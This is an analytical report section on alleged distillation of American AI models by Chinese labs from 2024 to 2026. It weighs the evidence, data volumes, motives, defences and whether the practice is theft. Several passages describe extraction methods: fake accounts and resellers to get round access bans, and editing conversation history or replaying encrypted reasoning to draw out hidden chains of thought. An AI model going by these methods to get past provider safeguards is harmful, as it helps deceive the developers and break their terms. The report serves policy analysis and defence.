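The agencies' advisory is weaker evidence than their standing suggests. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. Some could have helped with DeepSeek's updated versions in the spring of 2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the period the agencies give.

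The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence that allows training on its outputs. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before K3 appeared, so the data could have helped only at the end of K3's training. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to distill Fable, then gave up and turned to an older model. If that was the one case, Anthropic's evidence does not support the agencies' claim about K3. The agencies may have other sources, but they haven't published them.

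These mistakes give reason to doubt that the agencies measured what share of any model's ability came from distillation, though the phrase "critical core" implies they did. They don't show that the campaigns were imaginary. Anthropic's claims are specific, and the papers in the Reuters review show that Chinese researchers and companies, including Alibaba, openly train on American models' answers.

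### Replies and motives

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3. In July it told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek wrote that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not collected those answers on purpose. This is plausible, since the web was full of ChatGPT's answers by 2024, but DeepSeek's reply predates Anthropic's accusations.

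China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and accused Washington of a double standard. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, though she said she had not read the reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). In July, Beijing had countered that American developers trained their models on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. But in private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they promised nothing.

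All the accusers stood to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models, and both benefit if customers and investors think nobody could match them unaided. Anthropic also argued for export controls in its February announcement, writing that observers wrongly took Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed. The US government would also find it reassuring to believe that its rival depends on distillation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Texas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

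David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In July 2026 he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition", according to Transformer. These positions are compatible, because the labs whose models were distilled could exaggerate the value of distillation even if it happened on a large scale.

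### How much data was it?

Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to about 16 billion tokens if the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. DeepSeek reported pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if one company had collected all 16 billion, that would be about 0.11 per cent of such a set. The assumed length is a guess, though it fits the agencies' "billions of tokens" from "millions" of requests. If answers were ten times as long, the share would be 1.1 per cent.

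The table applies the same assumption to each company, using the size of the pre-training set it published for an earlier model.

| Company and period | Exchanges Anthropic alleges | Tokens, at 1,000 each | Share of the company's published pre-training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in the February 2026 accusation | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 0.001% of V3's 14.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days of July 2026 | 12.1 million | 12.1 billion | 0.08% of V3's 14.8 trillion |
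| Moonshot, in the February 2026 accusation | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 0.02% of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 23 billion | 0.15% of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 0.4% of Qwen3's 36 trillion |

Such small shares can still matter, because distilled answers go mostly into post-training, which uses far less data than pre-training. The Stanford group nearly doubled a model's score with 1,000 examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples to pass R1's skills on to six smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February could therefore have made up a fair part of a post-training set.

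The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. Some exchanges taught the student model nothing. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for ordinary software work. Anthropic's counts may include requests that a company later discarded, and they include customer requests that Moonshot passed on, which probably varied in value as training data. A grade, on the other hand, may be a single token and still influence the student model's training. MiniMax had nearly 90 times DeepSeek's volume in the February accusation, yet the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were mostly from other companies.

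### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to any leading Chinese model. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that outsiders do not know how much of Kimi K3's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot, which developed K3, had distilled OpenAI's models at all. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was in line with the existing trend for Chinese models, so if Moonshot distilled much more than before in the summer of 2026, the extra data produced no visible jump in that score.

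The largest numerical estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which credits distillation with about six months of the catch-up. That figure covers all the catch-up that the institute did not predict from computing power, including gains from better engineering. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

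It is hard to attribute R1 almost entirely to distillation, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and DeepSeek's published training method works without it. Answers from American models may have improved V3, the model DeepSeek started from, but they don't account for the method.

The best new evidence is what happened when American companies made distillation harder. By late November 2026 Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If these accounts are accurate, both companies relied on distillation enough that losing some of it delayed them. The accounts are also hard to reconcile with Moonshot's denial, which concerned K3 in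 particular. But the sources are anonymous, and the tighter American rules on renting chips, which took effect on 19 November, may account for some of the delay. Zhipu also still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

Distillation probably sped up the Chinese companies' post-training by months in some cases, but it probably didn't produce their base models. The public evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate. Chan expects limits on distillation to affect the models Chinese labs release between flagships, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on the flagships.

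### Did the warnings foresee it?

The warnings' arguments about stolen weights and a shrinking lead concern the theft of files, whether by spying, tricking an employee or breaking into software. None covers a rival that opens an account and trains its own model on the answers. By this reasoning, selling access over the internet was, if anything, the safer arrangement, because the developer could watch its customers and cut them off.

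The people who gave the warnings could have foreseen distillation. Academics had shown in 2016 that a customer could copy simple machine-learning models by querying them. In March 2023, a month before the student memo to CISA, a Stanford group released Alpaca, made by training Meta's smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods of attack in 2024, after the warnings had been published.

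### Would better security have stopped it?

Protecting the weights to SL5, RAND's highest level, would not have prevented distillation, because distillers want the model's answers, and even the sealed device that RAND proposed would let those out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the model through ordinary requests, and did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

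The defences that help against distillation resemble a bank's fraud checks. The agencies recommended verifying who customers are and watching for accounts that run day and night without a human user's pauses, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also suggested that a company could send suspected distillers to a weaker model, or vary its answers, without telling them. Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

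These measures make distillation harder, but a company can't remove the risk while it still sells useful answers. A customer wrongly flagged for distillation would also get worse service without being told. If Moonshot did turn to Google and Meta, one company's defences moved the problem to its competitors.

### Theft or breach of contract?

Bessent and Kratsios have both described distillation by Chinese companies as stealing. The case for that word rests mostly on the companies' methods. According to Anthropic, they used false accounts and resellers to get round a ban on customers in China, and targeted reasoning that Anthropic had deliberately hidden. On this view, taking only some of a model's abilities is still theft, and a company that spends billions developing an ability loses something real when a rival copies it for a few million. The developer also loses its lead, which was the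 harm the warnings were about.

The argument that distillation was not theft starts from the fact that customers paid for the answers. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of what the model writes for them, though they forbid using it to develop competing models. Breaking that condition is a breach of contract. Reuters stated flatly that distillation is not illegal, and the agencies wrote that the Chinese companies had violated "terms of use". American companies distil as well. Moon noted that Elon Musk had admitted that his company xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs. American labs also built their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

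Both readings group together quite different acts. A university that publishes a paper on training Qwen with o1's answers has acted openly, while a company that runs thousands of false accounts has deceived its supplier. Replaying encrypted reasoning to recover text that a company withheld from every customer is closest to theft as defined here, because nobody had a right to see that text. Even then, the attacker gets a record of how a model solved particular problems, which is much less than the weights or the recipe for making them.

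In practice, American officials have so far not treated distillation as theft. Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but Zhou found that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

### Verdict on claim 5

Claim 5 was that theft would erode the leading developers' lead and intensify the race. The lead did shrink, from about two years in 2023 to about half a year in late 2026, but the evidence contradicts the idea that stolen weights were the cause. There is no public case of a Chinese developer having a stolen frontier model, and published research, engineering, American chips and distillation are enough to explain Chinese developers' progress. It is still unknown whether stolen technical secrets saved anyone a month or two.

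A defender of the warnings could reply that distillation amounts to theft, since rivals gained from the leaders' spending without matching it. Karnofsky's argument does still apply, because a careful developer loses its spare time whether rivals copy its model through distillation or steal its files. But his remedy was for labs to guard their files, and a lab that had done so perfectly would have lost about as much of its lead.

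The dispute over distillation has clearly intensified the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments. The US has threatened sanctions, and China has promised countermeasures. There is much less evidence that fear of being copied made a leading lab hurry. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, which had complained about distillation more than anyone, was postponing its next model.
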